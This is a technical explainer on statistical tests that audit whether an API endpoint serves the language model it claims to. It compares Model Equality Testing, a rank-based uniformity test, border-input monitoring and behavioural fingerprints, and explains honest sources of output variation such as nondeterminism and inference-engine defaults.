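1. Compute the MMD between the reference answers and the endpoint's answers.
2. Pool all the answers, each still attached to its prompt, and remove the labels that show where they came from.
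3. Deal the pooled answers at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the MMD between the groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the MMD is at least as large as the original one.

The auditor flags the endpoint if the p-value is below the chosen limit, usually 0.05.

The four answers in the toy example can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways. Two of these splits keep the "AB" answers together and give an MMD of 2, and the other four mix them and give −1. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or about 0.33. Two answers from each source are too few to count as evidence, even though the sources never gave the same answer. With four answers from each source, there would be 70 possible splits, and the p-value would fall to 2/70, or about 0.03.

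This procedure is so popular because it respects the false-alarm limit at any sample size, according to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024). If both sources follow the same distribution, the original arrangement is no more likely than any other to produce a large MMD, so it ranks in the top 5% of arrangements at most 5% of the time. The guarantee also holds when the auditor tries only a random selection of the possible shuffles. In that case it is safest to include the original arrangement in the count, as *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) does in a similar test on microbial genes. If b of B shuffles produce an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is then (b + 1)/(B + 1). It can never be zero, and with 100 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/101,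 just under 1%.

The guarantee requires the answers to be independent draws. Some providers store answers and reuse them for similar prompts, and Gao and colleagues mention that Fireworks AI disclosed such a cache in 2024. If an endpoint returned the same stored answer ten times, its output would vary far less than the reference, and the test could flag it even if the right model had written that answer.

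An auditor who can easily sample from the reference can instead draw both samples from it repeatedly and record the MMD each time. This shows directly how the MMD varies when the models are identical. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for most of their laboratory tests, using a store of 15,000 answers per prompt from each full-precision model. When they repeated the main experiments on two models with the permutation procedure, the power was similar.

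### The laboratory result for Model Equality Testing

The main experiment used 25 prompts, each with a 100-character string from the English, German, Spanish, French or Russian Wikipedia and an instruction to continue the paragraph. Answers were at most 50 tokens long, and the temperature was 1. Each test used 250 answers from each source, or about ten per prompt, because the prompts were drawn at random. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten different sets of 25 prompts and set the false-alarm limit at 5%.

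The claimed models were Mistral 7B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The altered versions were lower-precision copies and watermarked copies, which choose tokens with a slight bias so that the owner can recognise the text later. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across these alterations.

This figure is for models from 2024 and an endpoint that used the altered version for every request. For individual pairs of models, power ranged from about chance level to 100%. It also depended on the choice of prompts. The test detected a 4-bit copy 49% of the time with 25 English prompts and every time with 25 French prompts. With ten answers per prompt, power rose as the auditor used more prompts.

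A test of a commercial API will often have less power than the headline figures, because the laboratory test compared tokens, while many APIs return only text, which the auditor has to compare character by character. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of power to the much larger number of possible strings. Two answers also fall out of alignment as soon as they use words of different lengths. For Llama 3 8B, the power to detect a 4-bit copy fell from 93% to 38%, and the power to detect an 8-bit copy fell from 79% to 30%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised power to 100% and 96%, respectively.

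The reference must also receive exactly the same input as the model behind the API. For chat models, the provider's software puts the customer's prompt inside a template. Gao and colleagues checked their templates by comparing their own prompt token counts with those each API reported. The default Llama 3.1 template, which inserted the current date, gave a count that did not match, so they used the Llama 3 template instead.

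Gao and colleagues published a Python package for running the test on one's own prompts. It pads the answers to equal length, computes the Hamming MMD and runs the permutation procedure. The MMD also measures how far apart two models are. Gao and colleagues estimated it for all pairs of 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size.

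The tests above use only sample texts from the reference model. Gao and colleagues also tried several tests that use the model's weights to compute the probability of each of the endpoint's answers. The best of these beat the sample-based tests when there were fewer than 1,000 answers in total but fell behind with more. This result surprised them because extra information should not reduce a test's power. They suspect that computing probabilities only for the answers that had appeared, rather than for all possible answers, biased the tests.

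### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Zhu and colleagues use the weights in a different way. They do not need the probability of every possible answer, only a way to judge whether the endpoint's answer is typical of what the claimed model writes for the same prompt. The test has five steps:

1. Send a prompt to the endpoint once and keep the answer.
2. Run the claimed model locally on the same prompt, with the same settings, to get 100 more answers.
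3. Give all 101 answers a score that depends on how the claimed model ranks their tokens.
4. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores, and express the position as a number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and check whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

To score an answer, the auditor feeds it through the claimed model token by token. At each position, the auditor ranks the whole vocabulary by the model's next-token probabilities, with the most likely token at rank 1, and records the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. A three-token answer with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46, and an answer that always uses the most likely token scores 0. The logarithm keeps one very unlikely token, with a rank in the tens of thousands, from dominating the average.

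Zhu and colleagues chose the log-rank score from five candidates because it best separated two versions of a model. The other candidates were the log-probability of the answer, the average rank without the logarithm, the entropy of the next-token distributions (a measure of how spread out they are), and the ratio of log-probability to log-rank. They compared the scores in 500 trials, each using 10 prompts and 50 answers per prompt from two versions of a model. The models and alterations used for this choice overlapped with those used to evaluate the finished test, so the evaluation results may be somewhat optimistic.

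### Why the ranks are uniform if the endpoint is honest

Let s be the score of the endpoint's answer. Its randomized rank is

r = P(score < s) + U · P(score = s),

where the probabilities refer to the claimed model's answers to the same prompt, and U is a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1.

Suppose the claimed model's answers to some prompt have only three possible scores: 0 with probability 0.5, 0.4 with probability 0.3, and 0.9 with probability 0.2. If the endpoint's answer scores 0, its rank is a random number between 0 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 gives a rank between 0.5 and 0.8, and a score of 0.9 gives one between 0.8 and 1. An endpoint that serves the claimed model produces these scores with the same probabilities, so the share of its ranks in each interval equals the interval's length. U spreads the ranks evenly within each interval, which makes them uniform overall; without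 it, they would take only three values.

If a substitute produces the same three scores with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, half of its ranks fall between 0.8 and 1. Ranks typically cluster near 1 like this when the substitute chooses words that are unlikely under the claimed model. An endpoint that runs the claimed model at a lower temperature picks top-ranked tokens more often, so its ranks cluster near 0 instead.

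The same argument works for every prompt, whatever its typical scores. A request for a poem may produce much higher scores than a request for a capital city, but an honest endpoint's ranks are uniform for both. The auditor can therefore send many different prompts once each and combine the results. Model Equality Testing cannot do this because it compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so it needs at least two answers per prompt from each source.

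In practice, the auditor does not know the exact probabilities and estimates them from the local answers. If a of the m local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer and b have the same score, Zhu and colleagues use

r = (a + U·b)/m.

The rank r is not perfectly uniform even for an honest endpoint. For example, with m = 100 local answers and no ties, r can only be a multiple of 0.01. *API-TAIL* makes the ranks exactly uniform with a corrected formula, r = (a + U(b + 1))/(m + 1), which treats the endpoint's answer as one of m + 1 interchangeable answers. With m = 100, the correction changes each rank by less than 0.01.

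### Testing the ranks for uniformity

The Cramér-von Mises statistic measures how far a set of numbers is from an even spread. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest, writes r₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th of them, and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

The terms (2i − 1)/(2n) are the positions of perfectly even ranks. For four prompts, they are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed ranks are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, each is only 0.025 from its even position, and ω² is 0.023. If they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61. When ranks are uniform, ω² exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag an endpoint that produced the second set. Real audits use many more prompts because a substitute usually shifts the ranks much less than in that set.

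Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed to reach a given statistical power is inversely proportional to the average squared gap between the cumulative distribution of the endpoint's ranks and that of a uniform distribution. Halving the gap everywhere therefore quadruples the number of prompts needed.

### What the single score leaves out

The test could detect every difference between two models if each possible answer had its own score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is impractical, and the average log-rank gives many answers the same score. For example, two-token answers with token ranks 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 2 and 2 all score 0.69, because log 1 + log 4 = 2 log 2. A substitute could shift any amount of probability between these answers without changing the distribution of scores, so the ranks of its scores would stay uniform.

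Differences can also cancel out across prompts. Suppose a substitute's ranks lean towards 1 on half of the prompts, with a density of 2r, and towards 0 on the other half, with a density of 2 − 2r. The two densities average to 1, so the combined ranks look uniform even though the ranks for each prompt are not. Perfect cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but partial cancellation would still reduce the test's power.

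Like the Hamming kernel, the log-rank score misses some differences in exchange for more power on small samples, but the two miss different ones. In the example with "hot day" and "hot night", the claimed model would rank "night" very low after "hot", so the log-rank score would detect the substitute that the Hamming kernel misses.

### The laboratory design and the area under the power curve

For their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 prompts per test from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They limited answers to 30 tokens, set the temperature to 0.5 and used a false-alarm limit of 5%. The claimed models were small open-weight models from 2024, with 2 to 11 billion parameters. They ran each test 500 times to estimate its power.

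Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how the test performs when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. They varied the substitution rate ρ from 0 to 1, measured the power β(ρ) at each rate, and summarised the resulting curve by the area under it:

AUC = ∫₀¹ β(ρ) dρ.

The area ranges from 0, for a test that never raises the alarm, to 1, for a test that always does, whatever the substitution rate. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would have an area of 0.05, so an area near 0.05 means that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has detected nothing. If power rose in a straight line from 5% with no substitution to 100% with full substitution, the area would be 0.525.

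The area is convenient for comparing tests, but tests with the same area can have very different power at a particular substitution rate. For example, a test with 50% power at every rate has an area of 0.5, and so does a test that never detects substitution at rates below 50% and always detects it at rates above. Only the first test could catch a provider that substitutes 10% of answers, and it would do so half the time.

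The ranking step improved detection of a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B. Zhu and colleagues compared the Rank-based Uniformity Test with a baseline that uses the same log-rank scores but pools them across prompts, then compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, another standard way to compare distributions. The baseline had an area of 0.017 and the Rank-based Uniformity Test 0.392. Typical scores vary widely between prompts, and in the pooled data this variation hides the small shift caused by the substitute.

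### How the two tests compare

The table shows what each test needs in its published laboratory design.

| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based Uniformity Test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the endpoint | 250 | 100 |
| Output tokens from the endpoint | up to 12,500 | up to 3,000 |
| Answers from the reference | 250 | 10,000 |
| Possible references | weights, official API or earlier samples | weights only |
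| Answers per prompt from the endpoint | about 10 | 1 |
| Source of prompts | Wikipedia extracts | real user conversations |

The Rank-based Uniformity Test reduces the number of API calls but needs far more local computation. For every answer from the API, the auditor has to generate 100 answers locally, or up to 300,000 tokens for a complete test. This is manageable for the small models that Zhu and colleagues tested on a single graphics card, but expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The auditor could reuse the local answers, but would then have to send the same prompts in every audit.

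The test also can't be used on proprietary models, because it requires their weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) excludes it because the paper's auditors can only send requests to an official API and a reseller. Model Equality Testing works in that setting because it needs only text from both. It can also compare providers with one another when no trusted reference is available. Gao and colleagues could not run the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 themselves, so they measured the distances between four providers' versions of it. Such distances can show that providers differ, but not which of them is serving the right model.

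Zhu and colleagues see the prompts as the main weakness of Model Equality Testing, because a provider could recognise and reroute them, as it could with benchmark questions. Ten copies of the same Wikipedia prompt are easy to notice, especially if the provider's software already looks for repeated prompts to reuse earlier computation. Auditors can make the test less conspicuous by using their own everyday prompts, but they can't avoid the repetition entirely. A single request taken from an ordinary conversation is much harder to recognise as a test. However, Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works and could, for instance, reroute the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

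In a direct comparison, the Rank-based Uniformity Test usually had a larger area under the power curve than Model Equality Testing. Each test used 100 requests to the endpoint, so Model Equality Testing had only 10 prompts with 10 answers each. That is a fair comparison for an auditor who pays by the request and can run local computation for free. It does not show how the tests compare when Model Equality Testing has its original 25 prompts and 250 answers, or when the auditor's computing costs also count. Both tests also assume that the auditor knows the provider's settings. When *API-TAIL* recalibrated them to tolerate a range of honest settings, neither could detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

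## Can one output token, or one word, be enough?

One output token can be enough to tell two models apart if the auditor finds a prompt for which their next-token distributions clearly differ. Such a prompt is hard to find without access to the weights. One method published in 2026 is to search for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. Another is to ask the model for a random number, colour or animal and count the answers.

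### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens tie for the highest score as the next token. Near temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time. After a border input with a two-way tie, each of the two tokens comes up half the time, however low the temperature. Almost any change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns only one of the tokens.

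For example, if two tokens are tied for the top score at a temperature of 0.01, raising one token's score by 0.05 increases its probability from 50% to 99.3%. If that token had started one point below the top score, the same increase would have no visible effect, because the token would still almost never appear.

### Why ties are so sensitive

The theory behind border inputs covers small changes to a model. Suppose a change moves the model's weights by a distance ε in some direction h, and the auditor samples n first tokens from one prompt. Chauvin and colleagues show that the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with a probability of about

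Φ(1.645 − √n · ε · SNR),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The prompt and the temperature matter only through the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, whose square is

SNR² = hᵀ Jᵀ F⁻¹ J h.

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each token's probability changes as each weight changes, so Jh is the signal. F is the covariance matrix of a single sampled token, which represents the noise from random sampling. Its inverse, F⁻¹, is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample determines the token probabilities.

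For a language model, the softmax simplifies this formula. Let vᵢ be the rate at which the change shifts the score of token i. Then

SNR² = Var(v)/T²,

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the next-token distribution. If only two tokens matter and they have probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)². Lowering the temperature shrinks T² in every case. If the scores tie, p stays at ½ and the ratio grows without limit. If they do not, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. The table shows SNR² for v₁ − v₂ = 1.

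| Temperature | Two tokens tied | Second token one point behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The required sample size depends on these values. Suppose a change shifts the difference between the two scores by 0.1, and the auditor wants 90% power. If the scores are tied, the auditor needs about 3,400 samples at a temperature of 1 but about 34 at 0.1. If they are not tied, the auditor would need more than 100,000 samples at a temperature of 0.1.

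Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for any number of tied tokens and call it a phase transition. The only exceptions are changes that shift all the tied scores equally, and a random change to the weights has zero probability of doing that. The result does not depend on the particular weights, so an auditor can use it on a model whose weights are secret.

### Why real models have ties

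If scores were exact real numbers, two of them would almost never be equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observed to rounding and to random variation between runs of the same model. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so scores of 19.97 and 20.03 would both round to 20.

Rounding alone may not make the output vary, because software that breaks ties by a fixed rule would return the same token every time. Variation between runs can tip a near tie either way. A provider that made its software fully deterministic might therefore remove the visible ties at temperature zero. An auditor could try a slightly higher temperature, which yields more border inputs, though they are less sensitive. Many endpoints also behaved differently at exactly zero than at very low temperatures, perhaps because their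 software treats zero as a special case.

### Finding border inputs and checking them later

The procedure, called B3IT, needs nothing but the first token of each answer:

1. Send many very short prompts to the endpoint, three times each, at temperature zero.
2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one first token.
3. Send each of these prompts 50 more times and store the answers as the reference.
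4. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compute the total variation distance between the new answers and the stored ones.
5. Average the five distances and raise the alarm if the average is too high.

Sampling each candidate three times takes the fewest requests on average, unless border inputs are very common. If a share f of candidates are border inputs with an even two-way tie, finding one takes an average of 4/f requests with two samples per candidate and 4/f − ⅔ with three. A fourth sample saves requests only if f exceeds 75%.

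The theory suggests an even simpler test, which raises the alarm whenever a token appears in the reference but not in the later sample, or the reverse. If a tie has collapsed onto one of its two tokens, this rule misses the change only when all 50 reference answers happened to be that token, which is practically impossible. False alarms are the problem. On an unchanged endpoint with an even tie, three later answers miss one of the two tokens with probability

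2 × (½)³ = 0.25.

With five prompts, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

Averaging the distances solves this. If the reference is evenly split, three answers that divide two to one have a distance of 1/6 from it, and three identical answers have a distance of ½. Suppose the auditor sets the alarm threshold at an average of ½ over five prompts. An endpoint on which all five ties have collapsed always reaches the threshold, while an unchanged endpoint reaches it only if all five prompts give three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. An auditor who also wants to catch changes that break only some of the ties has to set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

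### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on TinyChange, a benchmark of small, controlled changes to open-weight models. They used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and altered them in three ways:

- **Fine-tuning** on between 1 and 4,096 examples, one example per training step.
- **Pruning**, which sets a share of the weights to zero, from about one in a million to all of them.
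- **Random noise** added to the weights, with a standard deviation between 2⁻³⁰ and 1.

They tried 20,000 short prompts on each model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. To imitate a busy API, they mixed their queries with simulated traffic from other customers.

They measured accuracy by the ROC AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This differs from the area under the power curve that Zhu and colleagues use. With five prompts and three samples each, B3IT scored 0.9, and hourly checks for a year would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that uses only text, Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking, even though it uses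 only text.

Ten samples on each of five prompts worked better than 50 samples on a single prompt at the same cost, presumably because a change that leaves one tie intact is unlikely to leave all five intact.

The score of 0.9 is an average over changes of very different sizes, from barely measurable ones to the destruction of the whole model. The comparison also did not include quantized copies, which are among the most likely substitutes. An ROC AUC doesn't specify a false-alarm rate. With hourly monitoring, each endpoint is tested 8,760 times a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. In their 23-day trial on live services, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

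### How many endpoints have border inputs?

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 single-token prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised the share to 76%, and including endpoints that could answer only after some reasoning raised it to 78%. Only 69% had the five border inputs that the standard procedure uses. The sample included only cheap endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens.

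Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. When two endpoints served different models, a border input on one had almost the same odds of being a border input on the other as any other prompt (odds ratio 1.07). The odds ratio was 2.40 when two providers served the same model, which is a clear association but far from a guarantee that the same ties appear at both.

This limits the method to comparing an endpoint with its own past. If an auditor found border inputs on a trusted copy and tried them at a reseller, many of the ties would probably be missing even if the reseller were honest.

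### One-word answers as a fingerprint

To check a reseller on the first day, the auditor needs prompts whose answers stay recognisable across providers. Requests for something random work well because language models are poor at choosing at random. *GPT-4.1 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a web page by a company that offers an endpoint checker, lists GPT-4.1's answers to several such requests at a temperature of 1. The model answered "heads" to all 30 requests for a coin flip and "7" to all 30 requests for a number from 1 to 10.

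The table shows the answers of three models that were each asked 30 times, in English, for a random number from 1 to 100. The figures for the other two models come from *GPT-5.4 Behavioral Fingerprint* and *Claude Opus 4 Behavioral Fingerprint*.

| Answer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| 57 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 73 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 1 |

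The Jensen-Shannon divergence turns such counts into a distance. It compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it is always finite. It also equals H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y) is the entropy of P.

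For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, the entropies are 0.84 and 1.60 bits, and the average of their distributions has an entropy of 1.35 bits. The divergence is therefore 1.35 − 0.42 − 0.80 = 0.13. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the same calculation gives 0.83.

Two samples from the same model also differ by chance, so these numbers need a baseline. The three pages draw on an open dataset from July 2026, which contains about 326,000 answers from 165 models to 40 probes, each a short question in one of four languages. The median divergence is 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers to a probe, and 0.489 between halves from different models. On this one question, the divergence between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is therefore much closer to the same-model median than to the different-model median.

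Many models can also give the same answer to a single question. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they answered "serendipity" 41% of the time. Such a prompt does little to distinguish the models that give the same answer, so an auditor has to combine several questions.

### How often the fingerprint is wrong, and for which models

A verification test averages the divergence over the probes and accepts the claimed model if the average is below a threshold. A low threshold rejects more genuine models, and a high one accepts more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. For the 165 models, it depended on the number of probes:

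| Probes | Requests at 15 per probe | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 requests costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, depending on the model. However, the genuine comparisons used two halves of the same collection, so both came from the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the ROC AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

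Related models are the most likely to cause false matches. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances smaller than those between 95% of pairs of different models. But heavy further training can erase the resemblance. One Nemotron model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

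The overall error rate can be low even if the test performs very poorly on models from the same family. The evaluation compared each of the 165 models with the other 164, which made 27,060 false claims, and 7.3% of them (about 1,980) passed. About 2,090 of these comparisons were within the eight largest families, so a test that confused almost every pair of models from the same family, but never unrelated models, could have the same error rate. An auditor who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model from the same family needs the error rate for that pair.

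Hidden system prompts cause the opposite error, making the right model look like a different one. In *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, the company that offers the endpoint checker found that adding one prompt moved a GPT model's fingerprint by 0.46, about the typical distance between two different models (0.463).

### Longer random sequences

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weakness at random choice to recognise a model's exact configuration, including temperature, system prompt and quantization. It prompts the model for a random sequence of 500 symbols drawn from two options, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into bits. A classifier then uses 57 statistics of the sequence, many from a standard test suite for random number generators, to find the best match among known configurations.

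The sequences identify the model because it rarely gives the two symbols similar probabilities. For most pairs of symbols, one was more than twice as likely as the other at more than three quarters of the positions. The model's weights and settings therefore determine most of the sequence.

The first version of the paper reported 96.2% accuracy with eight requests, but this result came from a data leak. Some of the randomness tests return no value for certain sequences. The code filled these gaps with the average for the same configuration, which it computed before separating the training data from the test data, so the filled-in values revealed the correct configuration. Without the leak, the original method reached only 24.6%.

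Richardeau and colleagues then improved the method and tested it again on 237 configurations of 25 models. It now identifies the right configuration 60% of the time with eight requests and 77% with 32. It almost always identifies the underlying model, and most of its errors are about the system prompt or quantization level. It does worse on configurations that are new to it, which is the usual situation when a provider secretly substitutes a model. When 10% of the configurations were new, it flagged 41% of the samples from them, and only 23% of its flags were correct. At 500 symbols per answer, 32 requests also produce at least 16,000 symbols, so this is not a short-output test.

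### The choice of a tool

Many models can call tools, such as a program that sends an email or creates a calendar entry. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. The call may take several tokens, but the test uses only the choice. The standard version has 20 scenarios with 50 requests each and shuffles the order of the tools so that a preference for the first item in a list does not affect the result.

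The test compares the choices using the maximum mean discrepancy with the exact-match kernel. This kernel works better for tool choices than for long texts because each scenario has only about four to six possible outcomes, including "no tool", so exact matches are common. Given enough samples, the test can detect any difference in how often the model chooses each tool.

With 1,000 requests per endpoint, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never found a difference between a model and itself. It distinguished 94% of the pairs with ten requests per scenario, or 200 in total, and 66% with five per scenario. In a trial with 12 models, replacing the tool names with random strings did not affect the results.

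Wang and colleagues also tested whether a hidden system prompt causes false alarms. They added a blank message, a one-sentence instruction or a longer customer-service prompt to five small models, without changing the weights. AgentProv rejected the right model in 1 of 15 cases, compared with 10 for Model Equality Testing and 8 for the Rank-based Uniformity Test. With only 15 cases the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. The tradeoff is that AgentProv may accept an endpoint whose written answers have changed noticeably, as long as its choice of tools has not.

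### Sensitive tests and robust fingerprints

Border inputs are sensitive to almost any change, so they are useful to a customer checking whether an endpoint is still the same. A developer who suspects that a competitor has copied its model instead needs a fingerprint that still matches after further training or quantization, since the copy may have gone through either.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a fingerprint called LLMPrint. It uses prompts designed to make a model more likely to output one token of a chosen pair than the other, and it checks whether the suspect model favours the same tokens. If the prompts are too close to the point where the two tokens are equally likely, real derivatives of the model fail the test, and if they are too far from it, unrelated models pass. Border inputs, by contrast, lie as close to that point as possible, because they are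 used to detect changes, which show up as failed matches.

A robust fingerprint can therefore wrongly reassure a customer, because a match is evidence of the model's family, not its exact version. A quantized copy or a light fine-tune should still match, since the method counts both as the same model. Richardeau and colleagues found that LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool built to ignore small changes, usually identified models as the originals even after their safety training had been removed.

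### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some APIs hide this text. The first visible token may then come after hundreds of hidden ones, so its probability depends on them as well as on the prompt. Small random differences early in the reasoning can change the final answer. The customer usually pays for the hidden tokens too.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried to switch reasoning off. If an endpoint still returned nothing, they allowed it up to 2,048 reasoning tokens and read the first word of the reasoning instead of the answer. This failed on two endpoints that ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, where the API hid the reasoning completely.

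The dataset of one-word answers excludes endpoints with hidden reasoning that cannot be turned off. Some providers of the remaining endpoints ignored the instruction to turn reasoning off. Several leading chat endpoints reported about 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. An auditor can still compare the final words with those from an official API that reasons in the same way, but each sample then uses far more than one token.

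## How is honest variation told apart from substitution?

Two companies can honestly run the same weights and still produce different answers, so a test that counts every difference as evidence of substitution will flag honest providers. Some differences come from rounding and are too small to matter in a short answer. Others come from settings such as a default system prompt, which can change the output more than switching to a closely related model would.

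### Rounding and batch size

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order they add them in affects the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds many products to compute each token's score, and the software splits this work between the cores of a graphics chip.

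Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why one prompt can give different results at different times. The software decides how to split the sums partly from the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other customers are using the service. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

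A test on the first 50 tokens would have shown no variation for this prompt. Border inputs can vary even in short outputs because their most likely tokens are nearly tied.

Providers could remove this source of variation. When the lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. The serving program SGLang has since gained a deterministic mode based on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

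*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers, even with greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues measured how a change of chip affects detection tests by comparing three models on Nvidia A6000 chips with the same models on A100 chips. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the Hamming test flagged the A100 copies in 8% to 14% of trials, and the Rank-based Uniformity Test flagged them in 6% to 9%.

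### Inference software and its defaults

The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can have a much larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines with Hugging Face Transformers, a standard research library. They kept the weights, 16-bit precision, hardware, prompts and greedy decoding the same. One small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems with Transformers but only 61.87% with the engine Ollama.

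Two default settings explain most of this gap. Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes repeated tokens less likely. Switching it off raised the score by 11.67 percentage points. Ollama also inserts an extra start-of-text token, even when the user has supplied a complete prompt. Removing that token raised the score by 7.35 points.

After correcting such defaults, Pape and colleagues still found numerical differences, though these did not consistently raise or lower scores. For most engines, the log-probability of the top token typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01, or about 1% of the token's probability. Engines also differ in how they break ties between tokens with the same score. PyTorch, which underlies the research library, always picks the one with the lower vocabulary number, while the engine LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel hardware returns first.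 A border input on one honest host may therefore give a constant answer on another.

An auditor cannot reproduce every setup. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, and 79 of them were managed platforms or routers, whose users cannot control all of the software.

### Sampling settings and hidden text

Providers also choose the sampling settings that the customer does not specify. Besides the temperature, they can set top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that the answer already contains. At a temperature of 1, a presence penalty of 1.5 divides the odds of repeating a token by about 4.5.

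Even the official API may use such settings. *API-TAIL* found that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint. Some endpoints also ignore the customer's settings. *API-TAIL* tested 36 endpoints by sending each one 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the answers from six of them gave no clear sign that the temperature had changed.

Providers may also add text that the customer never sees, such as a default system prompt or a chat template. Gao and colleagues noticed that Together AI switched during 2024 to a Llama 3.1 template that includes the current date. Since then, the same request has given the model a slightly different prompt each day, even when the weights are the same.

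### The missing space

A formatting error can make an honest endpoint fail a test as clearly as a different model would. Hugging Face's Mistral 7B API dropped the space at the start of each answer and failed the Hamming test with a power of 1.00. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the power fell to 0.211. That is still above the 0.05 limit but not far from the 0.138 they measured for the same model on two types of chip.

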